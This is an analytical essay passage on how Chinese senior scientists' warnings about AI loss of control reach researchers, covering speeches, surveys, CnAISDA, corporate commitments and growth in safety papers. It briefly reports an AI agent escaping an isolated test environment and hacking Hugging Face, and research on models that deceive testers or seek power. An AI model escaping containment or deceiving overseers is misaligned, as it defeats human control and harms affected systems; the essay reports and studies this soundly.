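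### Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen: reliability first

Zhang Bo said in a 2022 speech that people had already lost control of robots, even though machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He and his colleagues had once expected this to happen only when the machines came close to human intelligence. By this he meant that neural networks are fragile, hard to explain and hard to steer.

He divides the history of AI into generations, starting with expert systems, which followed rules that people had written and were rigid. Today's systems learn from data and are unreliable. He wants a third generation that combines human knowledge with data, algorithms and computing power. Until it exists, he recommends thorough testing, supervision at every stage from research to use, and plans for repairing damage when something goes wrong. He treats deliberate misuse separately, as a matter for law and public opinion.

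He also sees a conflict between intelligence and control that better engineering may not remove. He argues that a machine that obeys completely can't be very intelligent, because intelligence needs some freedom and initiative. If he is right, every gain in capability means some loss of control, and Yao's hope for provably safe AGI looks harder to fulfil. One could answer that initiative in how to do a task is different from initiative in choosing the task, since an employee can be inventive and still accept being told to stop.

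Zhang Bo has also warned about superintelligence, saying that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. But in 2022 he dismissed the danger of people using AI to make weapons, a danger that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin later treated as urgent in the joint statement from London. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial interest in warnings about unreliable systems.

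In July 2024, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab proposed a rule for how much safety is enough. Under his "AI-45° Law", safety and capability should rise at the same rate, following a 45-degree line on a graph with one on each axis. He also suggested yellow lines as early warnings before the red ones.

The rule is easy to remember but hard to apply, because no unit measures both safety and capability. Nobody can therefore say what angle the present line has. If safety starts far behind, growing at the same rate as capability would never close the gap. He put safety's share of resources at about 1 per cent, so safety would have to grow faster than capability for some time.

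A paper from his lab also sorts safety techniques into a ladder with three rungs. Techniques on the lowest rung use training to bring a model's behaviour roughly into line with human values. Those on the second let people inspect the model and intervene in what it does, and those on the highest have the model reflect on its own values and actions. Logogram doubts some of the placements, since similar training methods appear on different rungs, and notes that some entries are research goals, not yet working tools. At WAIC in 2025, Zhou Bowen linked safety requirements to five levels of AI. A system at the fourth level, which would outperform 99 per cent of human experts in many fields, would need to be able to reflect on itself as it evolved, according to Concordia AI.

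Part of Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law may have come from abroad. Logogram notes that METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, had recently published a similar graph, with dangerous capabilities on one axis and protective measures on the other. At the same conference in 2025, an official from China's main economic planning agency cited the law as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. If Logogram is right about the influence, this is one of the few cases in which a Western safety idea visibly gained standing in China after a senior Chinese scientist put his name to it. But it gained that standing with an official, and the law's effect on researchers is harder to separate from Zhou's power to direct his own laboratory.

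### Zeng Yi, Zheng Nanning and Zhang Hongjiang: loss of control

Zeng Yi is the bluntest of the group about extinction. In July 2023, he told the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and long term. He said that people hadn't given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades. In a March 2024 interview that MIRI quotes, he said a superintelligence would see humans the way humans see ants.

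Zeng also doubts that today's AI is really intelligent. In slides for a talk, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he describes machines that only seem intelligent but may still be very risky. He thinks such a machine might learn to exploit human limitations to reach its goals if it can change itself. Tan had also said that AI systems don't understand what they are doing, but he took this as a reason to expect less of them. Zeng regards red lines as a passive defence and wants people to move on to an active one, in which humans and AI learn to live together. This is more hopeful than his warnings but much vaguer than a red line, and an engineer couldn't test a model for it.

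Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, began speaking publicly about these risks much later. In his keynote at WAIC in July 2025, he said that AI was already showing an ability to improve itself. He warned that once AI was in charge of its own training, it would develop faster and might go beyond what people could predict or control. He added that rushing to deploy AI might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight.

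Only one of his slides dealt with safety, but it attracted attention because he had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, on AI that April. Gao had led an earlier Politburo session on AI, so the leaders had heard from one scientist who soon afterwards warned of self-improving AI and another who in 2024 thought AGI was distant.

Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, gave the most concrete evidence. In September 2026 he cited an incident from that July, in which an OpenAI agent got out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He told Yicai Global (*Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*) that the damage mattered less to him than the fact that nobody had designed the system to be malicious. It had planned its own behaviour without recognising the risks.

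Zhang Hongjiang said global investment in safety was far from adequate and wanted developers to put more effort into testing models than into making them more capable. He compared AI with nuclear power, where he said most research money now goes to safety. He thought AI would be harder to control, because software leaves no seismic or satellite traces and companies all over the world are building it for profit. So he wanted supervision across borders, and said that national interests "must yield" when humanity's survival is at risk. Zhang is a partner at a venture capital firm, so he was asking for restraint in an industry where investors hope to make money. He also went further than Huang, his colleague at BAAI, who didn't want to hold back AI's capabilities.

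### How far apart are they?

None of these scientists attached a probability to catastrophe in the remarks described here, so the table records the strength of their language.

| Scientist | How likely is catastrophe? | When? | Main danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun | Possible, but he also has high hopes | AGI around 2045 | Machines that know more and work faster than people | A pause in 2023, stronger defences by 2025 |
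| Gao Wen | The default if AI improves itself without safeguards | Distant | An intelligence explosion | Theory, rules, monitoring and standards |
| Zhang Bo | People would lose control of superintelligence | Control is already slipping | Unreliable systems and deepfakes | A new generation of AI, testing and supervision |
| Zhou Bowen | No estimate | Rises with capability | Safety that lags behind capability | The 45-degree law |
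| Zeng Yi | A real risk of extinction | Short and long term | Superintelligence with no reason to protect people | Red lines, then coexistence |
| Zheng Nanning | Possible | When AI runs its own training | Self-improvement beyond human control | Less haste, more human oversight |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Serious enough to outweigh national interests | Warning signs in 2026 | Capable agents that do harm without malice | Testing and cross-border supervision |
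| Zhou Zhihua | Real if somebody builds a conscious machine | No date | Machines that disobey or replace people | Build only tools |
| Tan Tieniu | Human-like AGI isn't possible | Never | People who misuse AI | Laws and responsible researchers |

A 2021 survey suggests that such warnings weren't unusual among senior scientists even before ChatGPT. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports on 1,032 valid questionnaires collected in China. It defines strong AI as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence in every respect. The respondents included 63 people with honours from BAAI or one of three national computing, AI and automation societies. Of these, 72 per cent said strong AI would pose a risk to human existence, compared with 68 per cent of all respondents. But 79 per cent also said that people should develop it.

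At least half of the honoured group must therefore have held both views. They may have thought that the risk was small, that the benefits were larger, or that the question was remote, since only about 5 per cent expected AI to be able to adapt to its surroundings as well as a human by 2030. The survey had no question about the size of the risk. Its organisers also spread the questionnaire partly through their own contacts, and Zeng was already known for his concern about AI ethics, so people who shared that concern may have been more likely to answer. Even so, the result suggests that many of Yao's colleagues also saw a danger. He differed from many of them mainly in thinking that scientists should work on it now.

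The scientists also disagree about consciousness. Zhou Zhihua, Zhang Bo and the 2021 paper all connect the worst dangers with machines that become conscious. Logogram thinks Zhang Bo probably means something like having long-term goals and planning, but a reader who takes the word literally and believes that machines can't be conscious will see nothing to fear. Zhang Hongjiang's example avoids this problem, because the agent that hacked Hugging Face didn't need to be conscious or have bad intentions.

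### Does disagreement weaken the warning?

The disagreement matters if researchers rely on rank, because someone who would rather not think about AI risk can cite senior scientists such as Tan or Zhou Zhihua. It is also about more than emphasis, since a student can't treat AGI as impossible and also spend a career making it safe.

But unanimity would also have caused suspicion. Logogram notes that prominent Chinese figures sometimes repeat a message on official instructions, and that they have more freedom when the leadership hasn't settled its view. Scientists who contradict one another about AGI are probably not all repeating an official message. This was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now, because in July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI. Scientists who warn of it today may be following him, and those who doubt it have more reason to stay quiet.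 Zhang Hongjiang's remark about national interests, at least, went further than safely repeating Xi's words.

Logogram also suggests that some experts talk about safety to look like farsighted members of a global elite, and that this is more likely when their interest is recent and thin. By that test, Huang's decade of writing is stronger evidence of sincere concern than Zheng's single slide. The sceptics Tan, Zhou Zhihua and Lin spoke before ChatGPT was released and may have changed their minds since, so senior scientists may be less divided now than their published views suggest.

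Zhang Bo and Tan disagree with Yao about a good deal, but all three want AI that people can control and think scientists have work to do to achieve it. That agreement is enough to justify research on reliability, privacy or the detection of fakes, but not research on how to stop an AI from deceiving its overseers. That research makes sense only to someone who thinks an AI could deceive them. Eminent Chinese scientists disagree about whether one could, so a researcher can find support for either answer.

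## How could a senior scientist's warning reach working researchers?

A senior scientist's warning could reach researchers through teaching, conferences, control of jobs or government policy. Teaching and conferences work mainly by persuasion, so a messenger effect is most likely to appear there. Jobs and policy can also influence researchers who still think the danger is science fiction.

The actions of professors and officials are fairly well documented, but very few records show how junior researchers responded. Much of what follows about the researchers is therefore inference.

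### Teaching and supervision

A supervisor spends years with a student, can answer objections, and chooses many of the problems the student works on. If Yao has passed his worries on to anyone, it is most likely to his students in the Yao Class and the College of AI.

In March 2026 Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum, led a delegation to the college for a seminar on AI safety with Yao "and other experts", according to a brief mention in a Tsinghua University news item about the London statement. The university didn't name the other experts or say whether any students came. The visit shows that the college's staff talk to the organisers of the joint statements, which is to be expected because Yao is one of the convenors. A reading list or several dissertations on safety would be much better evidence that the warning reaches students.

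Stronger evidence comes from that July, when Yao presented a Tsinghua team's work at a closed session during WAIC. The team was working on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests for comparing models, and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that Yao named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion". Xu Wei, his deputy at one of the institutes he runs, also spoke about safety benchmarks.

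In his 2024 keynote, Yao called for research on how to evaluate alignment. Two years later, a team at Tsinghua, his university, was working on safety evaluation. University teams nearly always include students, so some Tsinghua students are probably doing safety research. They may not share Yao's fears, since creating a benchmark is also a respectable way to get a paper published.

Less eminent people also teach AI safety. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, describe a Chinese AI safety community whose courses often attract employees of AI laboratories. They were asking readers of LessWrong, a rationalist forum, for money and research partners, so they had reason to exaggerate their reach. But if their account is right, some engineers in China are learning about AI safety from a self-described "young team", which suggests that a messenger doesn't have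 to be a famous scientist to get a hearing.

### Conferences

In late April 2023 Lao Mein looked for an AI safety field in China and saw none. According to Sheehan, BAAI's annual conference about six weeks later included a full-day forum on frontier AI safety, where prominent Chinese computer scientists talked with Western colleagues. The forum shows how quickly senior people took up the subject after ChatGPT, but it doesn't refute Lao Mein, because a day of talks isn't a field.

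Researchers at BAAI's conference choose which sessions to attend, and a day on safety mostly attracts people who are already curious about it. Famous speakers can draw others, since someone who comes to see a Turing laureate may stay to hear the argument. This is a guess about the audience, because the accounts of the forum describe only the speakers.

A warning given at a conference's opening ceremony can reach people who came for other reasons, such as an engineer there to look at robots. Yao spoke at the opening ceremony of WAIC in Shanghai on 4 July 2024, and was much blunter than in his keynote to policy specialists the same day. Singer and colleagues quote him as saying that people had found a way to create a species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". This is stronger than the wording of any joint statement he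 has signed.

A year later WAIC held its first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI. The host was CnAISDA, which represents China among national AI safety institutes. In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Singer and colleagues describe CnAISDA's panels that week on the risks of AI agents and technical ways to verify what other developers are doing. They thought these ideas were probably new to many people in the audience.

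Of these sessions, the one with the best-documented consequence was a panel at BAAI's June 2024 conference, where several Chinese speakers responded to comments by Max Tegmark with enthusiasm for a Chinese AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues describe this as the first indication that China might set one up. CnAISDA launched eight months later. In this case, a foreign campaigner seems to have started the conversation, and Chinese experts with access to government then pursued the idea.

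### Control of posts, projects and laboratories

Most Chinese safety research happens inside institutions that senior academics run. Concordia AI identified 28 key research groups in July 2026, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Shanghai AI Lab contributed to roughly one in ten papers.

An American researcher who can't interest a professor in AI safety might join a nonprofit such as FAR.AI, but a Chinese researcher has few such options. EconoTimes reports that Nick Corvino, in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" because philanthropy is limited and there are few full-time roles. A foreign nonprofit that wants to fund them has to register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, which then receives the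 money. EconoTimes adds that the available figures don't show how much independent groups get, so Corvino may be exaggerating. But if he is even roughly right, a young Chinese researcher needs the approval of a professor or laboratory director more than an American does.

Zhou Bowen has that kind of authority at Shanghai AI Lab. In July 2025 the lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from frontier models, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The lab ran some of its tests with the British AI Security Institute's Inspect software. Zeng Yi directs a smaller body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which also appears to test Chinese models.

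It is harder to say how much of this work exists because a particular director was worried. Zhou first appeared publicly as head of Shanghai AI Lab in July 2024, and the following month Sheehan already counted the lab among China's most prolific producers of technical safety research. Zhou may have expanded the programme, but his speeches can't have created all of it. State priorities and the wish to publish could explain much of the rest.

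### From scientists' warnings to the Third Plenum

According to Sheehan, Chinese scientists spoke about AI risk first, and the Party's language followed. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative echoed the call for human control in the 2021 norms from Xue's committee. It came out in October 2023, the same month as the first version of Yao and Xue's joint article with Hinton and Bengio.

A few weeks later China attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, and signed a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. Sheehan notes that the declaration required nothing new of anyone and that Chinese officials were worried about being excluded from international rule-making, so they had a good reason to sign even if they thought the risks far-fetched.

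The most authoritative statement came in July 2024 from the Third Plenum of the Party's Central Committee, the meeting in each five-year term that sets economic and social policy. The plenum's decision included a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan thinks a closer translation is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like law.

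The clause uses the ambiguous word *anquan*, but the context narrows its meaning. The clause follows food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity in a passage on threats to public safety. The decision deals with AI-generated content in a different section. Sheehan concludes that the Party meant large-scale dangers comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics, not politically sensitive text.

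The Party's own explanations were less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province called in the *People's Daily* for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk for Concordia AI, Ng described other study materials that Xi had co-edited. They called for preventing risks in advance and referred approvingly to the international safety summits, European AI law and some American safety standards.

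None of these documents credits Yao or his colleagues. The wording on human control is the closest thing to written evidence of their influence. Scientists also had direct access to China's leaders, since Gao Wen and later Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI. The official report of Zheng's session in April 2025 warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Scientists probably affected how China's leaders talk about AI risk, but ChatGPT's release and the British summit came in the same two years, and no public record separates their influence from the scientists'.

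By 2026 the policy route had gone much further. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that Xi attended WAIC for the first time in July. In September it reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Anthropic researchers' warnings that AI could escape human control drew attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks.

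### How a Party document could change a career

Suppose a young professor wants to study whether language models deceive the people who test them. Before the Third Plenum, a cautious dean could have called this a foreign fashion. Afterwards, the professor could quote the Central Committee in a grant application. The dean could do the same when defending the new post to the university president, who is probably a Party official, even if none of the three believed that AI might kill everyone.

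This is a reasonable inference from how Chinese universities work, but none of the accounts of the plenum traces a particular grant from the Party's decision to a laboratory. Because *anquan* is ambiguous, a university could also easily divert the money to improving content filters and still satisfy the same priority. Safety is never the only priority, either. Sheehan notes that Chinese policy advisers like to repeat an old Party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which a dean could also cite.

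Regulation affects engineers more directly. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must register their models and assess the safety of their own services. In February 2024 a national standards committee published a document telling them to pay attention to long-term risks, including deception, self-replication, and help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. According to Ng, the document set no concrete tests for these risks. A draft national standard in May left them out, but a separate framework from the same committee later that year discussed them at length.

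Ng thinks regulators could fairly easily add frontier risks to the existing self-assessments. They might require every developer to check whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon. Engineers would then have to run the test even if they hadn't heard Yao's warning.

Government agencies can also reach a far bigger audience than a joint statement on a university website probably would. In March 2026 the Ministry of State Security published a guide to the hazards of OpenClaw, an AI agent, titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The title drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The ministry was worried about misinformation, though, which is a very different risk from human extinction.

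### CnAISDA and its foreign audience

CnAISDA is the clearest example of something the scientists and their allies have built. In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes, and a small group of well-connected Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. Singer and colleagues describe months of manoeuvring in 2024, when would-be national institutes appeared in both Beijing and Shanghai and several websites were presented as the site of one. In September Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA officially launched in February 2025, at an event that Xue's institute and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted during the Paris AI Action Summit.

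The association's eight founding members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One of these two bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had done little work on AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industrial development among the many safety specialists. Yao, Xue, Zeng and Zhou Bowen are among the association's leading figures, and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, has been its main public voice.

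With a network, the government did not have to choose between rival institutions. The network also cost very little compared with the British institute, according to figures from Singer and colleagues.

| | British institute | CnAISDA in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New government body | Network of existing institutions |
| Staff | More than 100 at its founding | None of its own |
| Annual budget | £50 million | None of its own |
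| Tests frontier models? | Yes | No, though some members do |
| Website | In the national language | In English only |

CnAISDA's website is a good clue to whom the association is for. Other countries' institutes had formed an international network without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) described CnAISDA as China's way of taking part in international discussions. The association's name also changes with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

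Testing models would have been much harder to arrange. Several ministries compete to govern AI, and an official tester could have slowed companies the government wanted to encourage. Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology were already testing models independently. AI Frontiers calls the association more of an "engagement platform" than the supervision system the Third Plenum had asked for.

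CnAISDA may be taking on a larger role. It held the closed session where Yao presented his team's benchmarks in July 2026, and it says it will continue to advance research on safety evaluation. But the speakers presented their own institutions' work, and the audience of about 70 included foreign delegations and embassy officials.

CnAISDA offers working researchers little directly. Its value is that it raises its members' standing. Singer and colleagues expect its influence to come mainly through the experts and institutions that gained political capital from the launch, and some of these employ safety researchers.

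### The people behind the famous names

Concordia AI has often organised Chinese AI safety events, which involves booking rooms, inviting speakers, translating slides and writing reports afterwards. Its founder, Brian Tse, said on Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Chinese AI* that the organisation helps to write national standards and advises government bodies. It also works with laboratories on their safety frameworks and holds forums at large AI conferences in China and Singapore.

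Tse started out in AI at Tsinghua, then became an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, founded at Oxford. Around 2019 Tse advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2, then worked with BAAI on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. So in at least one case, ideas from the English-language discussion reached Beijing through a young person who had studied in both places, without depending on an eminent scientist.

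Senior professors lend their names and judgement to projects like the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, while people few researchers have heard of do much of the drafting. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers to the report's first edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was on the writing team.

Zhang gave his starkest list of risks at a Concordia AI forum in 2024, and Xue and Zhou Bowen joined Bengio at another in 2026. If an engineer in the audience came away worried, the speaker would deserve only part of the credit, because the organisers chose the topic and scheduled a safety specialist to speak next. Concordia AI's direct work with laboratories may matter more than the speakers or the forums, since somebody at the laboratory then has to carry out the safety framework.

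Concordia AI's reports also make the field easier to find. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a 107-slide deck, identified 11 key research groups, which is useful to a student looking for a supervisor. But the deck, like the newsletter, is in English, so much of what foreigners know about Chinese AI safety comes from an organisation that exists to promote it. Its counts may well be accurate, but it has little reason to write much about researchers who heard a warning and ignored it.

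### What Zhipu's two signatures prove

In March 2024 Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, signed the Beijing statement on red lines. In May Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. Companies that joined promised to publish safety frameworks stating which levels of risk would lead them to act. Zhipu's decision to join is the best candidate for an example of a scientists' meeting changing what a Chinese developer did.

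The sequence fits that story well. The two documents are similar, since a red line is nearly the same thing as a risk threshold. Zhang Peng had just discussed red lines with Yao, Bengio and others, and the two-month gap is about as long as a company might need to prepare a public promise.

But the order of events rules out only that the Seoul commitments led Zhang Peng to sign in Beijing. He may have gone to Beijing because he already cared about safety, which would explain both signatures. Zhipu had close ties to Tsinghua, where its chief scientist, Tang Jie, is a professor, so Zhang could have heard the scientists' views long before the meeting. A young company that wants foreign customers also has commercial reasons to appear beside OpenAI and Google at an international summit.

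Other companies provide a rough comparison. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed the same Beijing statement, but Singer and colleagues don't list ByteDance among the Chinese companies that had joined the Seoul commitments by mid-2025. Kai-Fu Lee's company, 01.AI, and the developer MiniMax joined only in February 2025, eleven months after Lee met the scientists in Beijing. If the meeting strongly affected companies, it didn't affect them all equally.

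A request from closer to the state drew many more signatures. In December 2024, an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry released safety commitments very similar to Seoul's, and 17 Chinese companies signed them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The scientists may have helped to make such promises respectable, but most of these companies signed only when a ministry-backed body asked them to.

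A chief executive's signature doesn't show what the company's researchers think. It could still affect them, because someone has to write the safety framework and run the tests it requires. In 2025, however, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. Zhipu's internal plans from before March 2024 would show whether the Beijing meeting made any difference. Without them, one can say only that the meeting may have made Zhipu, which was already willing to sign, slightly more so.

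### Jobs or speeches?

In a discussion that Lao Mein started on LessWrong in 2023, one commenter argued that talking was not enough, because AI safety could not take off in China without a group of well-paid people doing technical alignment research. The commenter said that a salary of $50,000 to $100,000 would be high for someone with a doctorate in the field and would give the work prestige, and that without such jobs, safety looked like people playing at being researchers. The commenter expected more from hiring ten graduates in Shanghai to do technical work than from hiring ten expatriates in Beijing to build a community. In a sequel, *AI Safety in China*, Lao Mein similarly complained that the expatriates did almost nothing except field building and that it hadn't worked.

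This objection is strong, because ambitious students look at where the jobs are, and a lecture about extinction doesn't offer them one. But it was aimed at expatriate organisers, who could give talks but had few jobs to offer. A dean or the director of a state laboratory can give talks and also hire people. If Yao's worries lead him to start a team, they will be the reason for both his speeches and the jobs, and the speeches may help him get the money.

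The evidence that warnings lead to jobs in AI safety is suggestive. Yao has a safety evaluation team at Tsinghua, Zeng runs an institute, and Shanghai AI Lab employs people to test models for dangerous abilities. In each case, a scientist who has warned about AI has authority over people who work on it. However, the accounts include no salaries and no report of a warning leading to a particular post. Some staff may already have been doing similar research under another name.

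The clearest example of new jobs doesn't involve a senior scientist. In October 2026 ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, announced an alignment and preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Seed promised them computing power comparable to what its frontier model teams get. It gave a commercial reason for the team, saying that safety and alignment would determine whether companies could deploy models at scale. Li Hang had signed the Beijing statement two and a half years earlier, but in AsiaOne's account of the announcement, Seed doesn't credit him or any of the famous professors. If ByteDance was worried about what its own agents might do online, that would have been enough reason to hire.

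ByteDance's ten job posts seem to support the objection, but the company still needs people who can fill them. CMLKevin and Sun describe access to AI safety talent in China as "sorely lacking", and add that project leads in the laboratories prefer to assign senior researchers to making models more capable. Training people for these jobs takes years, and much of that training will happen at universities where Yao and his colleagues help decide what students learn.

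## Have Chinese researchers' views and work changed, and did the messengers cause it?

Chinese researchers publish several times as many papers on frontier AI safety as they did when the joint statements began, and in late 2026 some of the country's largest AI companies started publishing or commissioning safety tests. There is much less evidence about what these researchers believe. Some surveys cover students and others cover researchers worldwide, but no two of them used the same questions with similar people before and after the warnings.

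### Students in Beijing, April 2024

A month after the Beijing statement on red lines, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed students there and at Tsinghua, where Yao, Zhang and Xue are professors. They reported the results in the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*. They recruited 1,028 respondents through Treehole, online forums open only to each university's current students, and paid them 3 to 20 yuan each through WeChat. Checks on accounts and internet addresses kept out bots and outsiders. But students chose whether to answer, so the sample isn't random.

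Eighty per cent of the students agreed that AI would do society more good than harm, and 7.5 per cent disagreed. Seventeen per cent thought AI could threaten human existence, while 64 per cent rejected the idea. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, they put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters.

The students may have taken the risk from AI seriously even though they ranked it last, because someone can think AI less likely than nuclear war to kill everyone and still find the possibility troubling. American adults also ranked AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them almost the same question. When the students ranked only the risks of AI, existential risk came third, after surveillance and misinformation. But they do seem to have been less worried than Americans about extinction itself, since 44 per cent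 of American adults told the pollster YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to cause it.

Half of the students expected AI to eventually become more intelligent than people, and those at Tsinghua were less likely to expect this than those at Peking University. If the three professors had been persuading students at Tsinghua, their own university, one might have expected the opposite. The comparison is a weak test of their influence, because Tsinghua's students lean more towards science and reported knowing more about AI, and because expecting superhuman AI isn't the same as fearing it.

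Earlier Chinese surveys don't show a trend. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023) reports on an online questionnaire, conducted in China in spring 2023, about the open letter that called for a pause. Of the respondents, 27 per cent supported a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 6 per cent supported a pause on all research into large models. A year later, 35 per cent of the Tsinghua and Peking University students supported a worldwide pause of at least six months. The two surveys had different wording and different respondents, so the gap is little evidence that views changed.

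The 2021 survey by Zeng and Sun is hard to compare with the 2024 survey of students. In 2021, 68 per cent of respondents thought strong AI would put human existence at risk, but the question was about AI that already matched or surpassed people in every respect. A third of the 2024 students didn't think AI would ever be smarter than humans, so their lower level of concern may not mean that concern fell sharply after 2021.

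### What 4,260 AI researchers worried about

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London team (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) invited 99,516 randomly chosen researchers who had written AI papers posted online since 2020, and got 4,260 usable responses. The survey closed in July 2024, 20 months before the paper came out, so it can't show what researchers thought after the 2026 incidents with AI agents.

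One question asked respondents what worried them most about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, well behind malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) and jobs (7 per cent). Karanam, who sorted most of the 3,718 written answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure for existential risk was much the same in universities and companies. Alignment and control, which is closer to what Yao usually talks about, got 4 per cent. The team could file an answer under up to three categories, so these two may overlap, and together they cover at most about 7 per cent of answers.

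A person's top worry is a poor guide to how likely they think a catastrophe is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median estimate of 5 per cent, and a mean of 16.2 per cent, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Someone who accepts a 5 per cent chance of extinction could still worry more about fake news, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. They also note that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the 2023 survey. But they aren't neutral either, since they present their 3 per cent figure as a corrective to the attention speculative risks get in AI safety.

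The London team gives no separate figure for China. About 8 per cent of the respondents who named a country, or roughly 300 people, worked there. The team compared answers by gender, sector and attitudes to AI, but its only comparison by country was a check on whether British researchers differed. With 300 people, an estimate near 3 per cent would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, so a Chinese figure would be worth publishing. It would still describe an unusual group, because everyone surveyed had written papers and answered in English, and the Chinese researchers who do so are the most likely to have already come across Western arguments about AI risk.

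None of the other surveys described here gives separate figures for machine learning researchers in China. The 63 honoured scientists in Zeng and Sun's survey come closest, but they answered before ChatGPT existed. So there is no good evidence on whether Chinese researchers fear losing control of AI more now than they did in 2020.

### Nearly four times as many papers

It is easier to measure what researchers publish than what they believe. Concordia AI found that Chinese researchers wrote an average of nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before its May 2024 report. The monthly count in its July 2026 report was about 36 for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026, according to EconoTimes. The number of key research groups rose from 11 to 28 between the two reports.

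The first count is a six-month average, while the later two each cover a single month, which a conference deadline could inflate. Concordia AI may also have become better at finding papers, or less strict about which groups it considers "key". Without a count of all Chinese AI papers, it's impossible to tell whether safety research is growing faster than the field as a whole. Still, the count nearly quadrupled in about two years, and better counting is unlikely to explain all of that increase.

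Concordia AI counts research on frontier risks, not content filters, so the ambiguity of *anquan* matters less here. Its 2024 report described growing work on making language models forget dangerous knowledge, on misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and on testing models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". Yao and his co-signatories had declared power seeking a red line that March. The report came out two months later and covered the previous half-year, so some Chinese researchers had almost certainly begun studying the problem before the scientists signed anything about it.

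The most substantial piece of work is the risk framework that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2025, together with their tests of models. Lee traces the framework, with its red and yellow lines, to Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law. AI Frontiers notes that Chinese researchers had previously done little work on strategic deception, AI that carries out its own research, or weapons of mass destruction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the tests had brought the lab closer to British and American evaluators in both the risks it studied and its methods.

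The scientists' statements may have inspired the framework, since it uses the term "red lines" and two of the lab's researchers had signed the Venice statement. But the lab could also have copied the idea from the companies that joined the Seoul commitments in May 2024, which had already promised to publish similar documents, or from the British institute whose testing software the lab used.

Other Chinese testers have since joined in. Thorbecke (2026) reports in a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models. The laboratory found that the basic ingredients of a loss of control were already appearing and measurable.

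More research on a danger doesn't necessarily reduce it. Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. In May 2026, according to its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. If Chinese models follow this pattern, the researchers who build them have made less progress on loss of control, the problem Yao has stressed most, than on misuse.

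### What companies promised and what they did

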